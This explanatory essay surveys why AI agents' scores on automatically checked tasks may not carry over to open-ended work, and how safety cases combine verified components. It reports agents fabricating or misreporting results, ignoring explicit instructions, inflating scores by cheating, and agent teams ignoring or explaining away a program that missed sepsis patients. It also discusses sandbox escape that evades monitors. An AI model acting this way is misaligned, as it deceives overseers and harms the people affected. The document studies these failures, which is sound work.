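Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, at least 59.4 percent of which had faulty tests. Some tests required a specific function name that the task never mentioned, and others checked for unrelated features. The faulty problems make up at least 16 percent of the whole benchmark. METR found wrongly rejected patches for only one of 27 problems, but that sample was small, and OpenAI had looked where faults were most likely. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that leaderboards should disclose the hidden requirements their tests assume.

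The coding company Cognition has tried to build maintainers' standards into the grading. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, writing a short request and detailed criteria. Tests and language models apply the criteria, so no maintainer reads each answer. A solution that fails an essential criterion scores zero.

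One task is to write a function that prints warnings to the error stream and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output is the same either way, so a test of the program's behavior would pass. But if someone later changes how the function prints warnings, only the first line will change. The patch therefore fails the maintainer's criteria.

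Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) adds criteria for thoroughness, such as fixing every instance of a bug when the request mentions only one. Claude Opus 5.5 led at its release in October with 45.5 percent. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Cognition contrasts these tasks with Terminal-Bench 4, whose instructions spell out what the agent has to do. Three models have scores on both, and Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) also gives their results on an older version of Terminal-Bench.

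| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.9% | 57.9% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 92.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3% | 21.5% | 17.7% |

Much of the drop from the first column to the last may come from harder tasks rather than unstated requirements, since scores also fall sharply on Terminal-Bench 4, where the models rank in the same order as on FrontierCode 2.0. METR's study avoids differences in task difficulty because both verdicts concern the same patches.

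### What could explain the gap

Tests cover only the requirements that someone wrote into them, so an agent can pass them all and still miss what the user wants. This mismatch could explain the badly written patches in METR's study, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of them. Researchers could test this explanation by adding the missing requirements to the request and having the same maintainers review the new patches. It fits the agents' research papers less well, because Kirgis and colleagues gave the agents explicit rules about exploration time and paper length, which the agents acknowledged early on and later ignored.

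A researcher also has to choose which problem to pursue and which experiments would settle it. If the agent chooses badly, every experiment can be correct and still contribute little to the question, which is another failure of goal match. The combination rule can also fail. One of the original authors called it "a huge leap" for the agent to conclude that no useful signal exists after testing a few without success. That conclusion does not follow from the tests, even if every one of them was right.

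Researchers can measure how much the choice of idea matters by giving an agent a good idea and leaving it only the execution. Epoch ran a test close to this. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 did not match the SDPO paper's results, even though they had probably seen the paper in training, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the text, so execution was part of the problem. Chen and colleagues found that starting agents from human researchers' ideas did not improve their results on safety benchmarks, so a lack of good ideas does not seem to hold agents back there. But agents may still have trouble finding new ideas. In a contest to speed up the training of a model, Prime Intellect found that no agent produced a fundamentally new method, although some chose and interpreted experiments much better than others.

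Task length is a third possible cause. Small error rates compound over many steps, so the work could fail because of an error at a step that nobody checked. If length were the main cause, agents would also fail on long tasks with a complete check, and the gap would shrink on short tasks. The available evidence for this is limited. The human patches in METR's sample changed only about 17 lines on average, yet the gap was large. In the research projects, agents working on subtasks made up or misreported results five times, and the coordinating agent caught every case. Length may still matter in another way, because the agents followed their instructions less closely as the projects went on.

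Finally, training that rewards passing a check may teach a model to pass it without achieving its purpose. Here too, the model's goal does not match the intended one, but stating the requirement may not help because the model may already know it. In Epoch's test, transcripts show that both models recognized that the reruns would falsely inflate their scores.

METR's (2026) estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated attempts to cheat. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. According to R&D World, the estimate was about 11 hours if attempts to cheat counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

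Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and the agents dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them, so cheating does not explain why the research papers were rejected. When agents do cheat, that alone does not prove that training caused it. A developer could test this by comparing a model before and after training on tasks with an automatic check, using a second check of the same goal that was not used in the training.

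### Skills learned on practice tasks and subtasks

Gains from checked practice can be narrow even without cheating. In *Continuous Learning from Executable Environments*, Schröder (2026) trained small models to edit files with the text editor Vim. A larger model wrote the practice tasks from the editor's manual and supplied most of the solutions, and a program checked each result by running the edits. After the first round, the small models improved only a tenth to a fifth as much on a separate exam as on new tasks written in the same way as the practice tasks.

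Some skill transferred. One model initially solved none of the exam tasks, but after training it succeeded in up to 3.5 percent of attempts. A control model, trained on the same solutions with the requests swapped between tasks, still solved none. The gain was most likely small because of distribution shift, since the exam tasks came from a different source than the practice tasks. If so, the condition that fails is local correctness. The exam was too small to show whether later rounds helped.

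Agents can also reuse skills without further training by saving notes or code from earlier tasks. In *Break It Down, Pass It On*, Feng, Bijoy and colleagues (2026) compared skills drawn from whole tasks with skills drawn from subtasks, using three benchmarks and 11 models.

| Source of the saved skills | Text notes | Code |
|---|---:|---:|
| Whole tasks | −1.2 | −4.1 |
| Subtasks | +1.9 | +0.5 |

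The figures are average percentage-point changes in success rate compared with the same agent without saved skills. An agent that did not split its tasks also did better with the subtask skills than with its own, so the benefit comes from the skills themselves. A note about a whole task is specific to that task and can distract the agent on the next one. The Go solvers avoided this by storing each proof with an exact description of where it applied, which a written note usually lacks.

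The gain from subtask skills is small. On AppWorld, one of the benchmarks, splitting tasks without saving any skills helped more, raising the average success rate from 10.4 percent to 14.8 percent.

In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) let five agents keep their files and history across a series of machine-learning tasks. The agents' average lead over fresh copies of themselves was 24 points on a 100-point scale a quarter of the way through the time limit, but 1.2 points at the deadline. Experience helped the agents find good solutions sooner but did not consistently lead to better ones. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) likewise reports little evidence that models improve by playing a complex board game repeatedly.

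All of these experiments measured performance automatically, so they do not show whether skills from checked subtasks help with open-ended work. To test this directly, researchers could let an agent save skills from checked tasks, then have people grade the open-ended work it does with and without those skills.

### Whether the gap is a passing lag

One reply is that open-ended work is just harder, so agents will master it somewhat later. If so, the studies above describe the limits of particular models, several of which are already out of date. Owen and Bye themselves say that progress has been exceptionally fast and that recent models score far better than those from a year earlier.

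In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on Epoch's own work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met an average of 65 percent of the grading criteria. When an Epoch researcher tried to automate his own job in February, AI failed every task. The two sets of tasks differed, so the comparison shows the direction of change better than its speed.

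AI companies are delegating more of their research to AI agents. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes a project that began with a fairly underspecified prompt. It also reports Anthropic's statement that people make only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that agents' success rates at OpenAI generally rose between January and July 2026, but that researchers rarely delegated high-level planning. It adds that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

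Other results suggest that the gap has not closed. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that all five models fell below the target in a November test that gave agents 12 hours to develop their own experiments and measures of success. METR (2026) observes that agents outperform people on small research budgets but fall behind on large ones, and expects this pattern to end at some point.

In METR's patch study, approval by maintainers rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, which hints that the gap may be growing. But the difference was only weakly significant, and it shrank to about 4 points, with a very large margin of error, when METR included only the leading model at each time.

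If agents' performance on open-ended work only lags behind their performance on automatically checked tasks, it should improve even where nobody has built a check. Testing this would require new open-ended tasks for each generation of models, with people grading the work to the same standard each time. Reusing published grading criteria would not be enough, because developers could train models to meet them, and the criteria would then become another automatic check.

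## Safety cases built from verified components

Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power have long had to decide whether to rely on a whole system when they can test or prove claims only about its parts. They set out their reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe in a stated use. AI developers have begun to write similar documents, often for systems that combine models, monitors and other software.

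### From claims to contracts

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "the aircraft's control system is acceptably safe". Evidence might be a test result or a proof, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. In a traditional case, engineers split the top claim into claims about components, processes and operating conditions until evidence can support each one directly. This produces a tree of claims like those in debate, but without an opponent who has a reason to attack it.

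For a complicated system, a single tree can become unmanageable. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2025) describes an attempt to write one for a ferry that navigates by itself. The argument needed too many claims with too many links between them. Several organizations also shared responsibility for the ferry, and not all of them wanted to disclose their designs to the others.

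McGeorge and Glomsrud therefore gave each component a contract, which pairs a guarantee with the assumptions it depends on. A component satisfies its contract if the guarantee holds whenever all the assumptions do. In simplified form, the main contracts for the ferry are:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | Obstacles have the properties and behavior expected at that location | Data on the obstacles and on the ferry itself |
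| Motion planning | A valid route, a safe minimum distance and the data above; the positioning system moves the ferry as instructed | A next target that keeps the ferry safe |
| Positioning | A target | Movement of the ferry to that target |

The ferry as a whole has to keep a safe distance from obstacles, and the motion planner inherits responsibility for this.

Engineers can then examine the contracts one at a time. They ask whether each component's guarantee could fail even if all its assumptions held, and whether each assumption could be false even if whoever is responsible for it met their own guarantee. Suppose the awareness system guarantees accurate data only about the obstacles it detects, while the planner's contract assumes data about every obstacle. The ferry could then hit an undetected kayak without any component breaking its contract.

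A contract lists what a result depends on, much like the conditions for transferring a Go proof between move histories. But the list may be incomplete. McGeorge and Glomsrud note that without detailed knowledge of how the component works, nobody can be sure of having found every assumption.

The right guarantees also depend on how much of the world the safety case covers. McGeorge and Glomsrud use the example of robotaxis that obstructed emergency services. A robotaxi can protect its passengers and everyone near it on the road and still delay an ambulance. To prevent this, the city needs a further guarantee, such as that robotaxis will stay out of emergency lanes.

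### The rule for two components

The reasoning that combines contracts is called assume-guarantee reasoning. Let ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩ mean that any system containing component M satisfies G as long as A holds. For two components, the basic rule is:

1. ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨G₁⟩
2. ⟨G₁⟩ M₂ ⟨G₂⟩
3. Therefore, ⟨A⟩ M₁ and M₂ together ⟨G₂⟩

In the proof, A gives G₁ by the first line, and G₁ gives G₂ by the second. On the ferry, M₁ could be the awareness system and M₂ the planner. The planner's engineers do not need to know how the awareness system works, only that it provides the data they assumed. If they assumed something slightly different from G₁, they also have to show that G₁ implies it.

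All four conditions appear in this argument. The first two lines state local correctness. Closure holds if G₁ covers everything outside M₂ that M₂'s guarantee depends on. Goal match holds if G₂ is what the system needs, which logic cannot establish. The combination rule is the inference, which is sound for any two components.

*AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (Gopinath, 2026) extends this kind of reasoning to hierarchies of any depth, with a proof verified by the Lean proof checker. Each controlling component checks that the components directly below it agree to a change before the change takes effect. If every component meets its local obligations, the whole hierarchy meets the specification at the top. Gopinath also argues that a specification should list what the system must be able to do as well as what it must avoid, because a system that refuses every task would violate no prohibition.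 The theorem applies to a mathematical model, so anyone who builds such a system still has to prove that the running software matches the model.

### When each component assumes the other works

It is tempting to use a second rule in which each component relies on the other:

1. ⟨G₂⟩ M₁ ⟨G₁⟩
2. ⟨G₁⟩ M₂ ⟨G₂⟩
3. Therefore, M₁ and M₂ together satisfy G₁ and G₂

This rule is invalid because its two premises allow G₁ and G₂ to be both false as well as both true. Suppose two friends each promise to phone as soon as the other has phoned. If neither ever phones, both have kept their promises.

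The ferry's contracts contain a circle of this kind. The planner's guarantee depends on the positioning system moving the ferry as instructed, and the positioning system's guarantee depends on receiving a target from the planner. Engineers can often repair such a circle by induction over time. They show that both guarantees hold at the start, and that if both have held up to step *n*, both will hold at step *n* + 1, so both always hold. On the ferry, each new target would depend only on movements already made, and each new movement only on targets already sent.

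This repair works for guarantees that something bad never happens, because any violation would have to occur at some first step. It does not show that something good will eventually happen, because the two friends could wait forever without anything going wrong at a particular moment.

A safety case written in ordinary language can hide circular reasoning. A developer might trust a model because a monitor has found no deception, and trust the monitor because the model has shown no sign of trying to evade it. Both beliefs could be false. To break the circle, the developer would need evidence about one that does not depend on the other, such as a test of the monitor on a model trained to deceive.

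### Sixteen bugs around three verified systems

Computer systems with machine-checked proofs offer a direct test of how well such reasoning works in practice. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three programs that keep copies of the same data on several servers. Each had a proof that it followed its protocol, the rules the servers use to coordinate. The researchers spent more than eight months looking for errors, including errors in the protocols. They read the code and simulated network and disk faults.

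They found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashes if a request arrives in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | With incompatible software libraries, a tool can accept an incorrect program |
| Specification | 2 | A server may carry out a request twice if the network duplicates it |

None of the bugs was in the verified protocols. This was a success for the proofs, because Fonseca and colleagues also examined known bugs in mature, unverified systems and found many protocol errors.

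One of the bugs shows how an algorithm with a correct proof can still fail when an assumption is false. The verified algorithm in a system called Chapar assumed a reliable network, but the code around it sent messages in a way that could lose or duplicate them. In the researchers' test, one user stored the word "Request", and a second user read it and stored "Reply". The network then delivered an older update again, which overwrote "Request". A third user saw the reply but not the request that had prompted it, which the system was supposed to prevent.

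The bugs in the connecting code were failures of closure, since the proofs relied on outside behavior that did not occur. The two specification bugs were failures of goal match. The bugs in the verification tools threatened local correctness, because a faulty tool might report a proof where none exists.

All the bugs were in components that typically have only a few hundred lines of code, a tiny fraction of the unproved software that the systems rely on. Fonseca and colleagues therefore built a toolkit that mainly tests the connections between proved and unproved code. It detects 13 of the 16 bugs, but it would probably do less well on new ones, because they designed it around the bugs they already knew. The systems were research prototypes, and the search may have missed errors.

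Verified software has since become more common. In *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*, Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023) survey more than 30 systems in use, including compilers, operating systems, and software for aircraft and a nuclear power station. They decline to call any of these systems "bug-free", because a proof covers only the stated specification and depends on assumptions that may be false.

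Proving a design without proving the program leaves a larger gap. Raft, a widely used protocol for keeping servers consistent, has a machine-checked proof. Lim, writing for Antithesis in 2026, reports that the company, which sells a testing platform, found bugs in every Raft implementation it tested. Programmers had written these implementations from the protocol's description without verifying the code.

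The most serious bug that Lim's colleagues describe in detail was in HashiCorp Raft. The Raft protocol assumes that a server finishes handling one message before it starts on the next, but HashiCorp Raft handled one type of message separately so that servers could quickly confirm that their leader was still active. Such a message could change a server's record of who was leading while the server was in the middle of another operation. Different servers could then carry out different commands at the same point in the sequence, which Raft is designed to prevent. A proof about a design therefore applies to a program only if the program preserves the design's assumptions.

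### A neural network that turned an aircraft into danger

A true statement about a component can be the wrong one for judging the safety of the whole system. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, was originally designed around a very large table of advice, which researchers compressed about a thousandfold into 45 small neural networks. The networks take the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft and recommend a weak or strong turn to either side, or no turn.

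These networks became a popular test for methods of proving properties of neural networks. Most of that research concerned a single use of a network, proving, for example, that it recommends a turn if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. But the system gives new advice every second, and each turn changes the network's next input, so a proof about one piece of advice does not establish that a sequence of advice avoids a collision.

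Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, included the aircraft's motion in their analysis. They defined a near collision as two aircraft at the same altitude less than 500 feet apart. They divided all such situations into about 1.27 million groups and worked backward from each, one second at a time, to find which positions and advice could have led there. To keep the number of cases manageable, they rounded positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks. If a path led back to a point where the aircraft were beyond the system's range of about ten nautical miles, they replayed the encounter with the original networks and no rounding.

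This usually exposed a failure within a minute. Sensor errors, delayed turns and changes in the other aircraft's course or speed could not have caused it, because Bak and Tran's model excluded them. In one encounter, the aircraft was already moving away from the other's path when the networks turned it back into danger.

Random testing finds such failures much less efficiently than the backward search does. With both aircraft at the same altitude, it found an average of 17 failures per 1.5 million simulated encounters. In 150 million such simulations, no failure occurred with the aircraft carrying the system flying faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 882 feet per second. The low average failure rate was weak evidence about the worst cases, as with the rare loops that defeated KataGo.

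Bak and Tran still proved safety under narrower conditions. When the aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, a version of the system that always rounds its inputs was safe in every case they had to check. They found a failure of the original networks at 964 feet per second, just below that range. The contract should therefore include the speed range as an assumption. The study concerns an early prototype, so it is not evidence that collision-avoidance systems now in service are unsafe.

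Relating proofs about a model to the requirements of the system around it is still difficult. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend that engineers use a monitor that switches from the learned controller to a simpler, verified one when it detects danger, so that safety does not depend on the model. The safety case then has to show that the monitor will act early enough for the simpler controller to recover, which again depends on how the aircraft or vehicle moves.

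### Spera's three-capability example

In the failures described so far, either a component's assumption was false or the proof covered the wrong property. Spera's theorem concerns a more basic problem, in which each component is safe by itself but the combination is not.

For a set of capabilities A, let R(A) be everything that an agent with those capabilities can obtain by applying the available rules as often as it likes. The set is safe if R(A) contains nothing forbidden. Spera's example has three capabilities, *u₁*, *u₂* and *f*, and a single rule that *u₁* and *u₂* together produce *f*, which is forbidden. Then:

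- R({*u₁*}) = {*u₁*}
- R({*u₂*}) = {*u₂*}
- R({*u₁*, *u₂*}) = {*u₁*, *u₂*, *f*}

The first two sets are safe, but their union is not. For instance, one agent might be able to read confidential records but not send anything outside the company, while another can send email but has no access to the records. Neither can leak the records alone, but they can do so together.

Spera calls this failure "not a new mathematical observation" and presents the paper's contribution as formalizing it for AI agents.

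The theorem rules out approving each agent because it cannot reach a forbidden result alone and then letting approved agents work together without another check. A different individual check can provide a formal guarantee of safety. If no agent has *u₁* and no rule produces it, no team of these agents can reach *f*, but then no agent may read the records, even for a harmless purpose. Spera therefore goes too far in concluding that checking components individually and then combining them can provide no formal guarantee of safety, however carefully engineers design the components.

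The problem also disappears if every rule has only one precondition. A team could then reach only what one of its members could already reach alone, so R(A ∪ B) = R(A) ∪ R(B). But rules with several preconditions seem to be common. Spera found at least one such rule in 42.6 percent of 900 records of AI agents' tasks from two public benchmarks. This figure measures how often tasks need several capabilities at once, not how often combinations cause harm.

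A program with a full list of capabilities and rules can easily check a particular team. It pools the team's capabilities and applies the rules until no new capabilities appear, which takes time roughly proportional to the size of the list. Making the list is harder. It may be feasible for a fixed set of software tools, but developers often discover what a language model can do only after training it.

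### Properties that compose

Some properties of components do carry over to any combination, at a known cost. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, is a good example. It limits how much the published results of an analysis can depend on any one person's data, usually by adding random noise. An analysis M has this property with parameter ε if

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S)

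for every set of possible results S and any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data. With ε = 0.1, including a person's data can make any result at most about 1.11 times as likely.

If someone runs two such analyses on the same data, the limits multiply:

e^ε₁ · e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂)

The parameters therefore add up, even if the analyst chooses the second question after seeing the first answer. A hospital can set a total privacy budget of ε = 1 and allow ten analyses with ε = 0.1 each, without checking how each pair of results might interact. After 100 such analyses, the total reaches ε = 10, and this rule guarantees only that one person's data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 22,000, which is almost no protection.

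Other privacy methods do not combine so well. Suppose one hospital publishes data that narrows a patient's illness to flu, asthma or diabetes, and another publishes data that narrows it to diabetes, cancer or an ulcer. Each release leaves three possibilities, but together they reveal that the patient has diabetes. This is Spera's example in another form. Differential privacy avoids this problem because its guarantee holds whatever else an observer knows.

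Limits on the probability of failure also combine. If Fᵢ is the event that component *i* breaks its contract, then

P(at least one component fails) ≤ P(F₁) + P(F₂) + … + P(Fₙ)

whether or not the failures are related. Ten components that each fail at most once in 100,000 uses give at most a one in 10,000 chance that any of them fails. Engineers can therefore divide an acceptable level of risk among the components, much as a hospital divides its privacy budget. This bounds the risk of an accident only if every accident requires some component to break its contract. The leaked records and the kayak do not meet that requirement, because every part did what its developers had checked.

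### Teams of agents that are less safe than one

Good behavior in an AI agent is not known to combine in any of these ways. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 tasks. The teams were better at achieving business goals but gave less attention to ethical and safety goals.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026). In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The instructions were to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000. No program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them,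 which would bring the average cost to $1,445 even if it treated no one else. The agents therefore had to decide which goal to favor.

In some runs one agent did the whole task, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, all using the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the share of sepsis cases the program caught was about 59 percentage points lower when the team wrote it than when the single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but 1 to 5 points for the two less capable models.

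Greater capability did not always widen the gap. On a second task, building a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A developer therefore could not have predicted a team's behavior from the model's capability or from its results on one task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and so less likely to notice that it missed sick patients. When they did notice, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to another agent. Across the models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams. After the researchers accounted for whether any agent tested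 the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to about 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

This explanation needs some caution because it rests on a statistical association, and because the other Claude model that identified the behaviors from transcripts already knew how each run had ended. On the news task, the same behaviors consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model.

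Several natural remedies were unreliable, including a group chat and having agents review each other's work, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole program, and one agent became responsible for meeting them, with authority to change any part of the code. This brought every model's team back to roughly the single agent's level on the sepsis task, but closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6 on the news task.

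The original teams had a requirement for the whole program that no component's contract included. Each programmer could finish an assigned module correctly without anyone making sure the combined program caught enough sepsis cases. The ferry's designers avoided this by making the motion planner responsible for keeping a safe distance, and the safety lead has a similar role.

The comparison also depends on the single agent having made the right tradeoff between cost and missed cases. That seems reasonable when a missed case is fatal, but it is less obviously right on other tasks. All the models came from Anthropic, and teams of other models may behave differently.

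### What AI developers' safety cases rest on

Lee and colleagues explain why traditional safety cases do not fit AI systems well. Engineers normally define what a component should do before building it, and can expect it to behave the same way until someone redesigns it. But AI developers discover many of a model's capabilities after training. The company that uses a model may have no control over updates, so evidence about the model can become outdated even if the rest of the system stays the same.

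Their templates therefore allow for other kinds of argument and for continual updates. For example, a developer might argue that an AI system is no worse than the process it replaces. If the comparison covers the whole system in actual use, the developer does not have to infer the system's safety from its parts. But the existing process may never have had a safety assessment, so matching it does not establish that either is safe enough.

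OpenAI has begun to adopt the approach. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of incidents in which a model misbehaved.

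OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes several layers of protection. Models run in sandboxes during research, which are computing environments that limit what they can affect. OpenAI tests models' behavior and monitors them closely before and during use by staff, and adds further protections against misuse when it releases them to the public. The document also covers how OpenAI responds to incidents and discloses them.

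Much of the evidence in a safety case is about individual components. Suppose a developer has a switch that stops a model's output within 30 seconds of an order to halt. The developer can verify that figure by testing the switch alone. But whether 30 seconds is fast enough depends on what the model could do in that time and how long it takes someone to notice a problem and give the order.

Adding layers reduces risk by an amount that depends on how their failures are related. For a sandbox and a monitor, the chance that both fail is

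P(sandbox fails) × P(monitor fails, given that the sandbox has failed)

Suppose the sandbox fails once in 1,000 escape attempts and the monitor misses 1 percent of ordinary misbehavior. Multiplying these gives a one in 100,000 chance that an attempt succeeds undetected. But a model that can escape the sandbox may also be good at hiding its actions. If the monitor misses half of these escapes, the chance is one in 2,000, or 50 times higher. The safety case therefore needs evidence of how well the monitor detects attempts that get past the sandbox.

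A developer can avoid relying on safeguards by arguing that the model is not capable of serious harm. Lee and colleagues cite a template for making this argument about cyberattacks, in which tests of the model's capabilities are a central part of the case.

If a model cannot cause a catastrophe even when its safeguards fail, a safety case does not need to show that the sandbox and the monitor work well together. But it must cover everything the model can use, including tools and other agents, because capabilities can combine as they do in Spera's example. This argument no longer holds once a new model is capable of serious harm, and the safety case then has to rest on the safeguards.
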